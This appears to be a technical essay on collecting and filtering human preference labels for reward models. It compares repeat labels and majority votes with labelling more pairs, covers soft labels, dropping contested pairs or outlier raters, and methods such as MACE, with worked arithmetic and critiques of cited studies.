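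Gold scores have no natural unit either. If the gold model follows the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.3 between two responses means it gives the higher-scoring one a 57% chance of being preferred. The same difference could be trivial or large on another model's scale.

A new policy can also win most comparisons with the old one while having a lower average gold score. If its responses score 0.2 higher on 70% of prompts and 1 lower on the other 30%, its win rate is 70%, but its average score falls by 0.16. Someone who wants a policy that is usually a little better would choose the new one, while someone worried about its worst answers might keep the old one.

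## Repeat labels and majority votes compared with labelling more pairs

A developer who can pay for 30,000 labels could label 30,000 preference pairs once each, or label 10,000 pairs three times each and take the majority vote. The second dataset should have a smaller share of wrong labels, but the reward model would have only a third as many comparisons to learn from.

### What a vote of three does

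Suppose each pair has a correct label and each rater independently finds it with probability $a$. The majority is right if all three raters are right or exactly two are:

$$q = a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)$$

If three raters label each pair and each is right 75% of the time, all three are right on 42% of pairs and exactly two are right on another 42%, so the majority is right on 84%. Five raters would raise this to 90%. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) give the formula for any odd number of raters and point out that voting makes labels worse when raters are right less than half the time. For example, if three raters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right on 35% of pairs.

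Voting also raises agreement. If raters are each right on 75% of pairs and make errors independently, two of them agree on 62.5% of pairs, while the majorities of two separate groups of three agree on 74%. The labels also become more accurate in this case. But if the three raters in a group share all their errors, every vote is unanimous and the majority is still right only 75% of the time, so the two extra labels add no information. If they share their errors on half the pairs and judge the rest independently, the majority is right on about 80%.

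Voting helps less when some pairs are harder than others. On an equal mix of easy pairs (95% right) and hard ones (65% right), a vote of three raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, compared with 90% if all the pairs were equally hard. When raters differ in accuracy, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best rater. If three raters are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, their majority is right on 85.5% of pairs, so the developer would do better to use the best rater alone, if they could identify that rater.

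### What the same money buys

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong at random, learning a weak preference takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. A label from a rater with accuracy $a$ is therefore worth about $(2a-1)^2$ of a correct one.

A label that is right 75% of the time carries 0.25 units of information, so labelling three new pairs once each gives 0.75 units. Collecting all three labels on one pair and taking the majority vote raises accuracy to 84% but gives only 0.47 units, more than a third less.

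Part of the loss comes from split votes. In a 2–1 vote, two opposing labels cancel out, leaving as much evidence as a single label. When each rater is correct 75% of the time, 56% of votes split. Giving unanimous votes more weight would raise the value of a vote only from 0.47 to 0.52, because all three labels still concern the same pair.

The table's last column shows how much a new pair must cost, before labelling, for a vote of three to be better value than single labels.

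| Rater accuracy | Majority of three is right | Value of three labels on new pairs | Value of one three-way vote | Break-even cost of a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.7 labels |
| 75% | 84% | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.2 labels |
| 90% | 97% | 1.92 | 0.89 | 4.1 labels |

If new pairs cost nothing, single labels beat majority votes at every level of accuracy. Preference training is usually close to this case, because a language model can write more responses for very little money. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large-scale preference data project, each human-labelled pair cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Voting becomes better value when new pairs are expensive, such as when a specialist has to write each prompt.

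A developer who wants a majority of three can save some money by asking for the third label only when the first two differ. With raters who are 75% accurate, this gives the same majority label with an average of 2.4 labels per pair. Each label is then worth 0.20, still less than the 0.25 from labelling a new pair.

### When raters are barely better than chance

In the table, a majority vote is less useful than three new labels even when raters are very weak, but Sheng and colleagues found cases where repeat labels worked better although new examples were free. They took 12 ordinary classification datasets, simulated raters by flipping known labels at random, trained decision trees on the result and tested them against the correct labels. On a mushroom dataset, when raters were right 60% of the time, relabelling the same 100 examples worked better than adding new ones. When raters were right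 80% of the time and there were only 50 examples to relabel, adding new examples worked better.

Sheng and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the model is still improving as examples are added. If more examples barely help, cleaner labels may help more. The $(2a-1)^2$ rule leaves this out because it assumes the model averages out random errors efficiently, whereas a decision tree can fit some of them. A reward model can also memorise wrong labels, so repeat labels might also help it more than new pairs, but these experiments can't show at what accuracy this would happen.

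They also tried making each new example cost three times as much as a label. When raters were right 60% of the time, taking the majority of five labels per example beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

Which examples got the extra labels also mattered. In another test, every example started with three labels from raters who were 60% accurate. Spreading further labels evenly gave an average accuracy of 73.7%, while sending them to examples on which both the existing votes and the trained models were uncertain gave 79.5%. Relabelling the examples with the most evenly split votes worked badly in the long run, because most of the labels went to a few examples whose votes stayed divided, and examples with unanimous but wrong votes got no further labels.

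### When the labels are for testing

Adding more single-labelled pairs to a test set makes the measured accuracy more precise, but not closer to the true accuracy. If 25% of the labels are wrong, a reward model whose true accuracy is 85% scores only 67.5%, however many pairs there are. Taking the majority of three labels on each pair would raise that score to 74%. A developer who only wants to know which of two reward models is better can use single labels on many pairs if the label errors are random, because those errors shrink the difference between the scores without reversing it.

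A test meant to capture how people disagree needs many more than three labels per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the combination of items and raters that gave reliable comparisons between models with the fewest ratings. That combination almost always had more than ten raters per item, although the total was often below 1,000 ratings. Measures that depend on the whole spread of answers gained most from extra raters. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, which describes the same work, illustrates why with two items that both get the majority label "toxic", although the majority is much larger for one of them.

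Even these numbers may be too low if the calculation leaves out the habits of individual raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), including them raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations.

### Learning who is reliable from single labels

Repeat labels also show which raters often disagree with the others. A developer who collects one label per pair can still estimate how reliable each rater is. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) train a model on the raw labels, then compare each rater's labels with its predictions to estimate the rater's reliability. They then retrain the model using those estimates. Each rater has to label enough examples for the comparison to be informative.

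Khetan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the model's error. For a fixed number of labels, this limit is lowest with one label per example if raters are right at least 82.5% of the time, while repeated labels give a lower limit if raters are right less often. But the actual error can be far below the limit, and in their experiments single labels did better than repeated labels even when raters were much less accurate than this threshold.

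One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 100 simulated raters. About a fifth of the raters were always right, and the rest chose labels at random. With the total number of labels fixed, the new method made the fewest errors when each photograph had one label. A standard method for weighting raters, which compares them only with each other, did better with five labels per photograph than with one. Single labels were therefore better only when the training method could identify the random raters without repeat labels.

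The result for single labels was the same on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with simulated raters, and on MS-COCO, which had labels from real crowdworkers. The MS-COCO test is the most relevant to preference data because real raters share some of their mistakes. But the crowdworkers marked which objects appeared in a photograph, and people usually disagree less about that than about which of two answers is more helpful.

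If most raters favour friendly responses, the first model will score those responses higher, and the method will then classify raters who don't favour them as unreliable.

### Evidence from preference data

A direct test on preference pairs would fix the total number of labels and vary only how many each pair gets. Several recent studies come close but vary something else.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives a theoretical limit on a reward model's error that is lowest when each rater labels a single example. With a fixed group of raters, some error remains no matter how many examples each labels. This is a reason to spread labels over many people, but it doesn't show whether they should label the same pairs or different ones.

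*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends having raters pick the best of a larger set of responses when human labels are scarce, and collecting more comparisons from smaller sets when labels are cheap. The extra effort of choosing from a larger set makes each comparison more informative, rather than adding a second label to the same one. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) likewise aims to get more from a fixed number of labels by choosing which pairs to compare.

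More pairs don't always help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set hardly improved the reward model. With a curated set of about 290,000 pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. This shows that the arithmetic above applies only if the new pairs are as useful as the old ones. It doesn't show that repeat labels would have been a better use of the labelling budget, because the curated pairs differed from the uncurated ones in much more than the number of labels.

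For AI raters, *AIR* (2025) found that scoring each response once worked better than more elaborate ways of combining judgements. This may be because a model tends to repeat its mistakes when it judges the same response again.

Researchers could run the missing test on MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers labelled every pair. They could train one reward model on a single randomly drawn label per pair and another on all four labels from a quarter of the pairs, then test both on the same held-out pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) already draws one of the four labels at random for training, to imitate how developers usually collect preference data.

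### Keeping the vote share

Developers who already have several labels per pair can keep the share of votes as a soft label instead of reducing the votes to a majority. A 2–1 vote for response A then becomes 0.67 instead of 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this with MultiPref and counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so two votes for A, one for B and one tie give A a soft label of 0.625.

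With a soft label $s$ for A, the reward model's loss on a pair becomes

$$L = -\,s\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-s)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is A's reward minus B's. This is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = s$. A soft label of 0.67 therefore asks the reward model to put A about 0.69 ahead of B. A majority label sets $s$ to 1, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart, exactly as it would after a unanimous vote.

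Over many similar pairs, some majorities go to B and limit this push, but the learned gap is still too large if the vote shares reflect what people really prefer:

| Raters who prefer A | Gap learned from vote shares | Gap learned from majorities of three |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 67% | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.92 |

Random label flips shrink the reward gaps between responses, and majority voting widens them. If raters disagree because they make mistakes, majority voting partly corrects the shrinkage. Suppose everybody prefers A but 25% of labels are mistakes. Vote shares then give a reward gap of 1.10, while majorities of three votes give 1.69, which is closer to the true gap. If raters disagree because the responses are about equally good, majority labels make a slight preference look strong, and training will push the policy too hard towards the favoured response.

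Three votes give only a rough estimate of the share of raters who prefer one response to the other. If the true share is two thirds, three raters will still all agree a third of the time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) studied this problem with CIFAR-10H, which has many human labels for each of 10,000 photographs. Training on the full vote shares gave a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.070 for majority labels, while accuracy differed by only about one percentage point.

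They also tried drawing one vote at random for each photograph on each pass through the data. On average this gives the model the same training target as the soft label, and with the full set of votes it worked equally well. With only five votes per photograph, models trained this way predicted the full vote shares slightly better than models trained on soft labels. That comparison rests on five training runs, too few for the difference to stay statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

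Graded labels also have some support in reward models. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) compared labels with two, three and five levels and found that finer labels produced more accurate reward models on both familiar and new kinds of data. Sheng and colleagues found that keeping the split of votes, instead of only the majority label, helped when raters were right 60% of the time but made no difference when they were right 80% of the time.

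### Overconfidence after a majority vote

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines how majority labels affect a model's confidence. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. This is a classification task, and the paper doesn't test reward models or RLHF.

They trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from Google. The first learned from majority labels and the second from vote shares. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and they averaged these outputs to get a prediction. They then looked at "boundary" posts, which some raters called hateful and others offensive but nobody called normal.

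| Trained on | Accuracy, raters unanimous | Accuracy, raters disagreed | Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| Separate raters | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

Keeping the vote shares made the model less confident in its mistakes but no more accurate. All three models were about 69% accurate overall, so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen no difference between them.

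Muhumuza and colleagues call the majority-trained model overconfident, but its confidence on mistakes isn't enough to show that. A perfectly calibrated model is still wrong on 29% of the answers it gives a 71% chance, and its confidence on those mistakes is 0.71. Averaging 106 outputs that disagree also lowers confidence almost automatically. The CIFAR-10H result is better evidence of overconfidence because it compares the model's probabilities with how often it was right across all the test photographs.

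A developer could run the same check on a reward model by asking new raters to judge pairs on which the original raters split 2–1. If the reward model gives the majority's choice a 90% chance and only 60% of the new raters choose it, the model is overconfident.

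## Keeping or dropping pairs on which raters disagree

When raters disagree on a pair, a developer can drop it instead of using the majority vote. The disagreement may come from a mistake, but it can also have other causes, and the votes alone don't show which one applies.

### What a split vote can mean

Suppose three raters compare two responses and vote 2–1. There are at least four possible explanations:

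- A mistake: one rater missed a false claim or clicked the wrong button. Dropping the pair removes one wrong label and two right ones.
- A near tie: the responses are about equally good, and the same raters might vote differently tomorrow. Dropping the pair removes evidence that the two rewards should be close.
- An unclear prompt: the user asked for a "short" summary, which one rater took to mean two sentences and the others a page. Dropping the pair removes an example of a request that other users will make.
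- A difference in values: one rater wants blunt advice and the others want gentle advice. Dropping the pair hides the fact that some users want something else.

Asking raters to judge the same pairs again helps to distinguish disagreements over values from those over nearly equal responses, because people should repeat a choice that reflects their values but may well reverse one between near equals. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use stored information about them, had ten raters judge the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% for responses they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for those they had called "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that difference could be chance. But the raters often didn't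 repeat their own choices, so differences in values can't explain all the disagreement between people.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose using this kind of evidence before filtering. They split the variance in ratings into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{artifact}} + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{preference}}$$

Disagreement can be an artifact of raters changing their answers when they see the same question again, or see it in another order or wording. It can also reflect different preferences, when raters each stick to their own answer but differ from one another. A developer could drop pairs where the artifact accounts for much of the disagreement and keep those where raters consistently disagree. This would require extra labels, and a rater who misreads the instructions the same way every time would look like someone with a genuine preference.

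### What dropping split votes does to the rewards

Suppose a share $p$ of raters would choose response A over response B. Three of them vote, and the developer keeps the pair only if the vote is unanimous. All three choose A with probability $p^3$ and all three choose B with probability $(1-p)^3$. Over many similar pairs, the reward gap that a well-fitted Bradley–Terry model learns is therefore

$$\log\frac{p^3}{(1-p)^3} = 3\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

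Dropping split votes triples every gap:

| Raters who prefer A | Pairs kept | Kept pairs that favour A | Gap without filtering | Gap after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 26% | 65% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 44% | 96% | 1.10 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 86% | 99.99% | 2.94 | 8.83 |

In the middle row, a quarter of raters prefer B, and the filter cuts the share of labels favoring B from 25% to 4%. The filter works very well if those raters are making a mistake, but if they want something different from the majority, it removes most of the labels that record their preference. We can't tell which is true from the votes, because they are the same in both cases.

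Every reward gap grows by the same factor, so the responses keep their order and, with enough data, held-out accuracy stays the same. The policy can still change, because tripling every reward has the same effect as dividing $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, by three. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy further from its starting model. A developer who sees this larger change may attribute it to cleaner data, although lowering $\beta$ would have had the same effect.

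The filter also discards data, most of it from close comparisons. In the dataset from earlier sections, half the pairs are easy (raters are right 95% of the time) and half are hard (65%). Raters vote unanimously on 86% of the easy pairs and 32% of the hard ones. The kept labels are 96% correct, but nearly three quarters of them are on easy pairs.

### Summaries sorted by agreement

Gooding and Mansoor tested whether reward models need contested pairs. They took the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, kept those with more than one rater, and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each:

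- highest agreement, with preference for comparisons that many people had judged
- lowest agreement, with the same preference
- a spread of agreement levels in proportion to the original data
- a random sample

They trained a reward model on each set, starting from T5-XXL, a Google language model with 13 billion parameters, and tested all four on the same 1,267 randomly drawn comparisons. The model trained on the spread set was the most accurate and improved fastest. The one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst.

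The lowest-agreement set did poorly because when 22 people split 11–11, any single label is random, and 2,000 random labels teach a reward model nothing about summaries. The result shows that contested pairs are bad training data by themselves, but not that they do harm in a mixture. Both the spread and random sets contained some contested pairs.

Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. These are the figures for the most accurate version of each model:

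| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Gooding and Mansoor emphasise that the spread set did best on coherence and relevance, which automatic measures capture poorly. They suggest that models trained on pairs with different levels of agreement learn different aspects of quality. But the spread set did much worse than the highest-agreement set on factual consistency, which many developers would care about more than coherence or relevance. On average, the two sets did equally well.

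Gooding and Mansoor say that the random set's agreement levels are close to those of the spread set, because few comparisons had repeat labels to choose from. Yet the models trained on the two sets had correlations with factual consistency of 0.69 and 0.35. If similar samples can give such different results, chance could explain most of the differences between the models trained on the highest-agreement, spread and random sets. Gooding and Mansoor don't mention repeating any training runs, so there is no direct estimate of the variation due to chance.

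They also used the reward models to train policies from T5-small, a much smaller model. They scored the policies' summaries with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary. The policy from the spread set again scored best before the policies began to overfit, and the one from the lowest-agreement set scored worst. The policy from the highest-agreement set didn't improve its scores on two of the three versions of ROUGE, even though its reward model was fairly accurate. Gooding and Mansoor think this reward model may have learned superficial signs of quality. That is plausible, but word overlap is a weak test of a summary, and ROUGE matched experts' coherence ratings less well than three of the four reward models did.

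The equal set sizes allow a fair comparison of 2,000 contested and uncontested pairs. But to measure the effect of dropping contested pairs from a dataset and training on the rest, Gooding and Mansoor would also have needed a reward model trained on the full dataset.

They suggest that developers stop paying people for easy comparisons. If raters mostly agree because one response is much worse, a developer can generate that kind of pair automatically, for example by adding grammatical errors to a good summary, and save raters for comparisons of tone, conciseness or factual accuracy.

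### When the test pairs are contested too

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chatbots for engaging conversation, compared two sets of data sampled from user traffic. One set had a single rater per pair, and the other contained only pairs on which three raters agreed. The researchers trained reward models on each set and tested them on held-out pairs of both kinds.

The trained models scored almost the same as untrained baselines on the single-rater test set but clearly higher on the unanimous test set, by 4.02 percentage points for one type of reward model. A developer using only the single-rater test set might have concluded that the training had failed.

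Dilution may explain part of the difference. If raters would agree unanimously on a third of randomly chosen pairs, and the reward model improves by 4 points on those and not at all on the rest, it improves by about 1.3 points over the whole set. Unanimous pairs are therefore useful in a test set for detecting whether a reward model has learned anything, as long as the developer also checks contested pairs for signs of harm.

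*CharacterFlywheel* found that lower-agreement data was still effective for training. The researchers suggest that the reward model could average out noisy judgements from people with different perspectives. They add that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. What people find engaging is largely a matter of taste, so the result may not apply to questions with a right answer.

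### Selecting pairs by the gap in reward

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion to Gooding and Mansoor. They train an initial reward model on all the data and calculate the absolute gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. They then train a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps.

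Their argument starts with how a single label misrepresents a close preference. Let $p$ be the probability that a rater would choose the response marked as chosen. The usual loss treats $p$ as 1, which is an error of $1-p$. Averaged over the dataset, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2$$

This is small when most preferences are strong and similar in strength, which is the kind of data the filter selects.

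The argument doesn't prove that filtering helps, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In the full formula, Lin and colleagues multiply this quantity by the average squared gap between the two rewards, and selecting pairs with large gaps increases that average. Errors in individual labels also cancel out over many similar pairs, so a reward model can learn the right probability without filtering.

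Lin and colleagues used HH-RLHF, which left them with about 120,000 pairs for training reward models. They kept between 40% and 100% of the pairs and compared each filtered set with a random set of the same size. They trained policies with PPO from three language models, and one with DPO. GPT-4 then compared the policies' responses to 512 prompts with the chosen responses in the dataset. The table gives the policies' win rates:

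| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

The best filtered sets kept 40% to 60% of the pairs. Choosing the best subset size after seeing the results exaggerates the gain from filtering over the full dataset, which had only one attempt. For Mistral, even a random 60% of the pairs beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, and there is no obvious reason why dropping pairs at random should help. But the random subsets also had several attempts, and the large-gap subsets beat the best of them by 6 to 11 points. This advantage over random subsets held at nearly every subset size, so it probably isn't due to chance.

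It is less clear that the reward models got better at judging responses. Their accuracy on the test set was about the same whether the pairs were filtered or random. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the reward model gives to the chosen response, did rise, but stretching the gaps between rewards would usually raise it without changing which response scores higher.

Wider reward gaps could also explain the better policies. Razin and colleagues showed that a policy can learn faster from a reward model with large gaps than from a more accurate one with small gaps. Unless Lin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale, the ones trained on filtered data may have changed the policies more. They could check this by training policies with the full-dataset reward model at several values of $\beta$ and comparing the best of these with the best policy from the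 filtered data.

GPT-4 was also the only judge of the policies. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues had it judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. It gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest reward gaps, and those verdicts matched the dataset's labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of pairs. Filtering by reward gap may therefore favour pairs whose labels GPT-4 agrees with, which would help the resulting policies when GPT-4 is the judge.

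### Do the two studies conflict?

Gooding and Mansoor select pairs by counting the votes on each one, while Lin and colleagues use a reward model's output for the pair, which depends on what the model has learned from other pairs.

The gap between the initial reward model's scores doesn't always reflect how much raters agree. Suppose every rater spots an invented fact in one response and votes for the other, but the reward model is bad at checking facts and scores the two about equally. Lin and colleagues' method would drop this pair because the gap is close to zero, although the reward model could learn a lot from it. Now suppose the reward model gives long answers much higher scores, but half the raters dislike them. A pair with one long and one short response would have a large gap and a split vote, and the method would keep it.

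The filter also isn't designed to find wrong labels, because it uses the absolute gap. If the initial reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one, the gap is large and the pair stays in the dataset with its label unchanged.

Where the studies overlap, they mostly agree. Both found that training only on the closest pairs works very badly. When Lin and colleagues kept only the pairs with the smallest gaps, accuracy fell below 50%. Both also report problems with training only on the clearest pairs. The benefit Lin and colleagues found shrank when they kept less than about half the data, and they suspect the reward model had learned too simple a preference.

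Size may explain some of the remaining difference. Keeping 60% of 120,000 pairs leaves 72,000, which probably still include many hard comparisons, whereas a set of 2,000 high-agreement pairs may contain very few. Label noise also matters. HH-RLHF has a lower agreement rate than the summary dataset, so its close pairs may contain more mistakes, and removing them would do more good. Researchers would have to apply both filters to the same dataset, with several raters per pair, to settle the question.

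### A filter that guarantees agreement

*HelpSteer2* filtered out disagreement at several stages. At least three people rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale. If their helpfulness ratings spanned more than two points, *HelpSteer2* added two more raters and kept the three ratings closest together. It then dropped prompts where the ratings of either response still spanned more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. In total, it excluded about half of the annotations collected.

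Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after the last step. Some of the first increase may reflect better labels, because the developers clarified the guidelines, for example on how to rate a response when the prompt was unclear. But over the same period they also removed untrusted raters and people who often disagreed with the others, and discarded outlying ratings. The published figures don't separate the effects of these changes. The developers acknowledge that some differences reflect personal preference and say they chose the two-point limit as a compromise between losing data and keeping noise.

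A reward model based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1 after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. The gap is weak evidence about the effect of filtering, because the newer dataset also has different prompts and raters, and its responses came from stronger models.

Wang and colleagues used a similar procedure for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose raters choose from −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped pairs where those labels spanned more than two points, and then dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. Together, these rules keep a pair only if its three most similar labels favour the same response. Three labels on the same side of zero always pass. If the labels are on both sides, they either span at least three points or are a mixture of −1 and 1, whose average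 rounds to zero.

A filter like this produces a high kappa almost regardless of the labels. Imagine three raters who choose one of the six points at random. In a quarter of the pairs, all three will land on the same side by luck. Among those pairs, the average squared difference between two raters is 4/3, while chance would give 28/3, so

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{4/3}{28/3} \approx 0.86$$

If −1 and 1 were counted as neighbouring points, it would be 0.77. The actual dataset reached 0.878. Its labels are not random, since the raw kappa was 0.489 and about 70% of the pairs were kept, rather than the quarter expected from random labels.

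Wang and colleagues did test whether the filter improved the reward model. They trained three versions from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the same method:

| Training data | RewardBench | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Pairs with a wide spread put back | 92.7 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| Same, using all labels instead of the closest three | 92.3 | 98.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 |

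This is the most direct evidence for dropping contested pairs, because the filtered model did better than one trained on more data from the same source. The effect is small, though, and Wang and colleagues give only one score per version. When they retrained the filtered version without 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, which they describe as "not very different". Yet they count an equal drop in the table, from 92.7 to 92.3, as a further degradation. They also reported each version's best RewardBench score from several checkpoints and learning rates, which made the results more subject to chance.

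RewardBench marks one response in each pair as correct, so it is poorly suited to detecting harm from the filter. A reward model that had become overconfident on matters of taste would not score lower for it.

The experiment also doesn't test the larger of the two exclusions, which removes the 22% of pairs whose labels average zero. Wang and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so including a pair with a strength of zero has no effect on training. For the model to learn from these pairs, they would need a loss that accepts ties, such as one with a soft label of 0.5.

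### Unanimous ratings and toxic responses

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, make the strongest claim for keeping disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. An average of 3.1 people rated each response for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale.

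The researchers handled disagreement about toxicity in five ways and used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version of the data. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change compared with the untrained models, along with the amount of data each method had to start from:

| Treatment of disagreement | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
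|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information, and that majority votes and consensus filters suppress minority perspectives. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring unanimity.

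Requiring unanimity may have done poorly simply because it left too little data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, which leaves roughly 260 unanimous ones. The paper doesn't give the exact number or say how many training pairs each method produced. The researchers acknowledge in the supplement that the consensus method leaves fewer examples, but they report no run in which the other methods had equally few. They matched the number of ratings when they compared demographic groups. Without a similar control here, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from losing contested responses and how much from losing most of the data.

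The 85% also overstates how much raters disagreed, because a response counted as contested even if one chose "agree" and another "strongly agree". A looser rule that dropped responses only when raters chose opposite sides of the scale would have kept more data.

Averaging is a better test of whether disagreement itself is useful. It leaves one label per response and removes any record of who disagreed, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating, and the researchers describe the two as comparable. If the model needed information about disagreement, averaging should have done noticeably worse. The result fits better with raters making random errors, which averaging largely cancels out.

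That would also explain why majority voting did hardly better than using one rater. On a five-point scale, there is no majority when two raters disagree or when three all give different ratings. The researchers broke such ties at random, so majority voting often amounted to picking one rater's opinion. For ratings of 1, 2 and 4, the result could be any of the three, whereas the average rounds to 2. When three raters choose between two responses, one response always gets a majority, so these results don't show that voting would do as badly on ordinary preference pairs.

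A model can also become less toxic without following its raters more faithfully. One that gave the same bland reply to every prompt would score very well on toxicity even if its raters hated it. The researchers started with "uncensored" models, which are more willing to produce offensive text, so training had plenty of toxicity to remove. GPT-4o-mini's toxicity scores agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on 50 responses, which is evidence that the scores measure toxicity, but not that they measure what the 1,095 raters wanted.

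In the same paper's demographic comparison, men tended to rate the responses as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings became less toxic than models trained on men's, by 0.035. A developer who wanted only to lower toxicity could therefore discard the men's ratings, but doing so would not preserve the disagreement between the groups. To test how well the models reflect each group's views, the researchers could ask new raters from the same groups to judge the trained models' responses, and report separately how satisfied the people in the minority were.

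## Removing raters who disagree with the others

Developers can drop raters instead of pairs. They score each rater on how well their labels agree with everyone else's, then remove the lowest scorers. This is meant to remove spammers, who answer without reading to get paid faster, but a careful rater with unusual opinions also gets a low score.

### Three ways to score a rater

Suppose ten raters judge 100 pairs of responses. On 50 pairs, all ten choose the same response. On the other 50, the same two raters always disagree with the other eight, perhaps because they like blunt advice. In each half, the majority picks the first response 25 times and the second 25 times.

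The simplest score is a rater's average agreement with the others. A rater in the majority matches all nine others on half the pairs and seven of the nine on the rest, for an average of 89%. A dissenter matches all nine on half the pairs and only the other dissenter on the rest, for an average of 56%. Someone who clicks at random would score 50%, so the dissenters score much closer to random clickers than to the majority.

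Correcting for chance does not solve this problem. A dissenter agrees with each majority rater on half the pairs, which gives a kappa of 0, the same as a random clicker would get. Agreement with the other dissenter raises the dissenter's average kappa to 0.11.

If the developer removes the two lowest scorers, agreement among the remaining raters rises from 82% to 100%. This removes a view that 20% of the raters held, without anyone judging a pair more carefully. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) warn in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that removing low-agreement raters always improves the agreement score, whatever the quality of their labels. The lowest scorer is below average by definition, so removing them raises the average, and there is no natural point at which to stop.

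Hovy and colleagues offer a statistical model, MACE, as an alternative. It assumes that each item $i$ has one true label $T_i$. Rater $j$ gives that label with probability $\theta_j$, called the rater's competence, and otherwise answers out of habit. The habit $\xi_j$ is a set of probabilities, such as "always the first option" or "each option equally often", and has nothing to do with the item. The probability that rater $j$ gives label $a$ is therefore

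$$P(A_{ij} = a \mid T_i) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a = T_i] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

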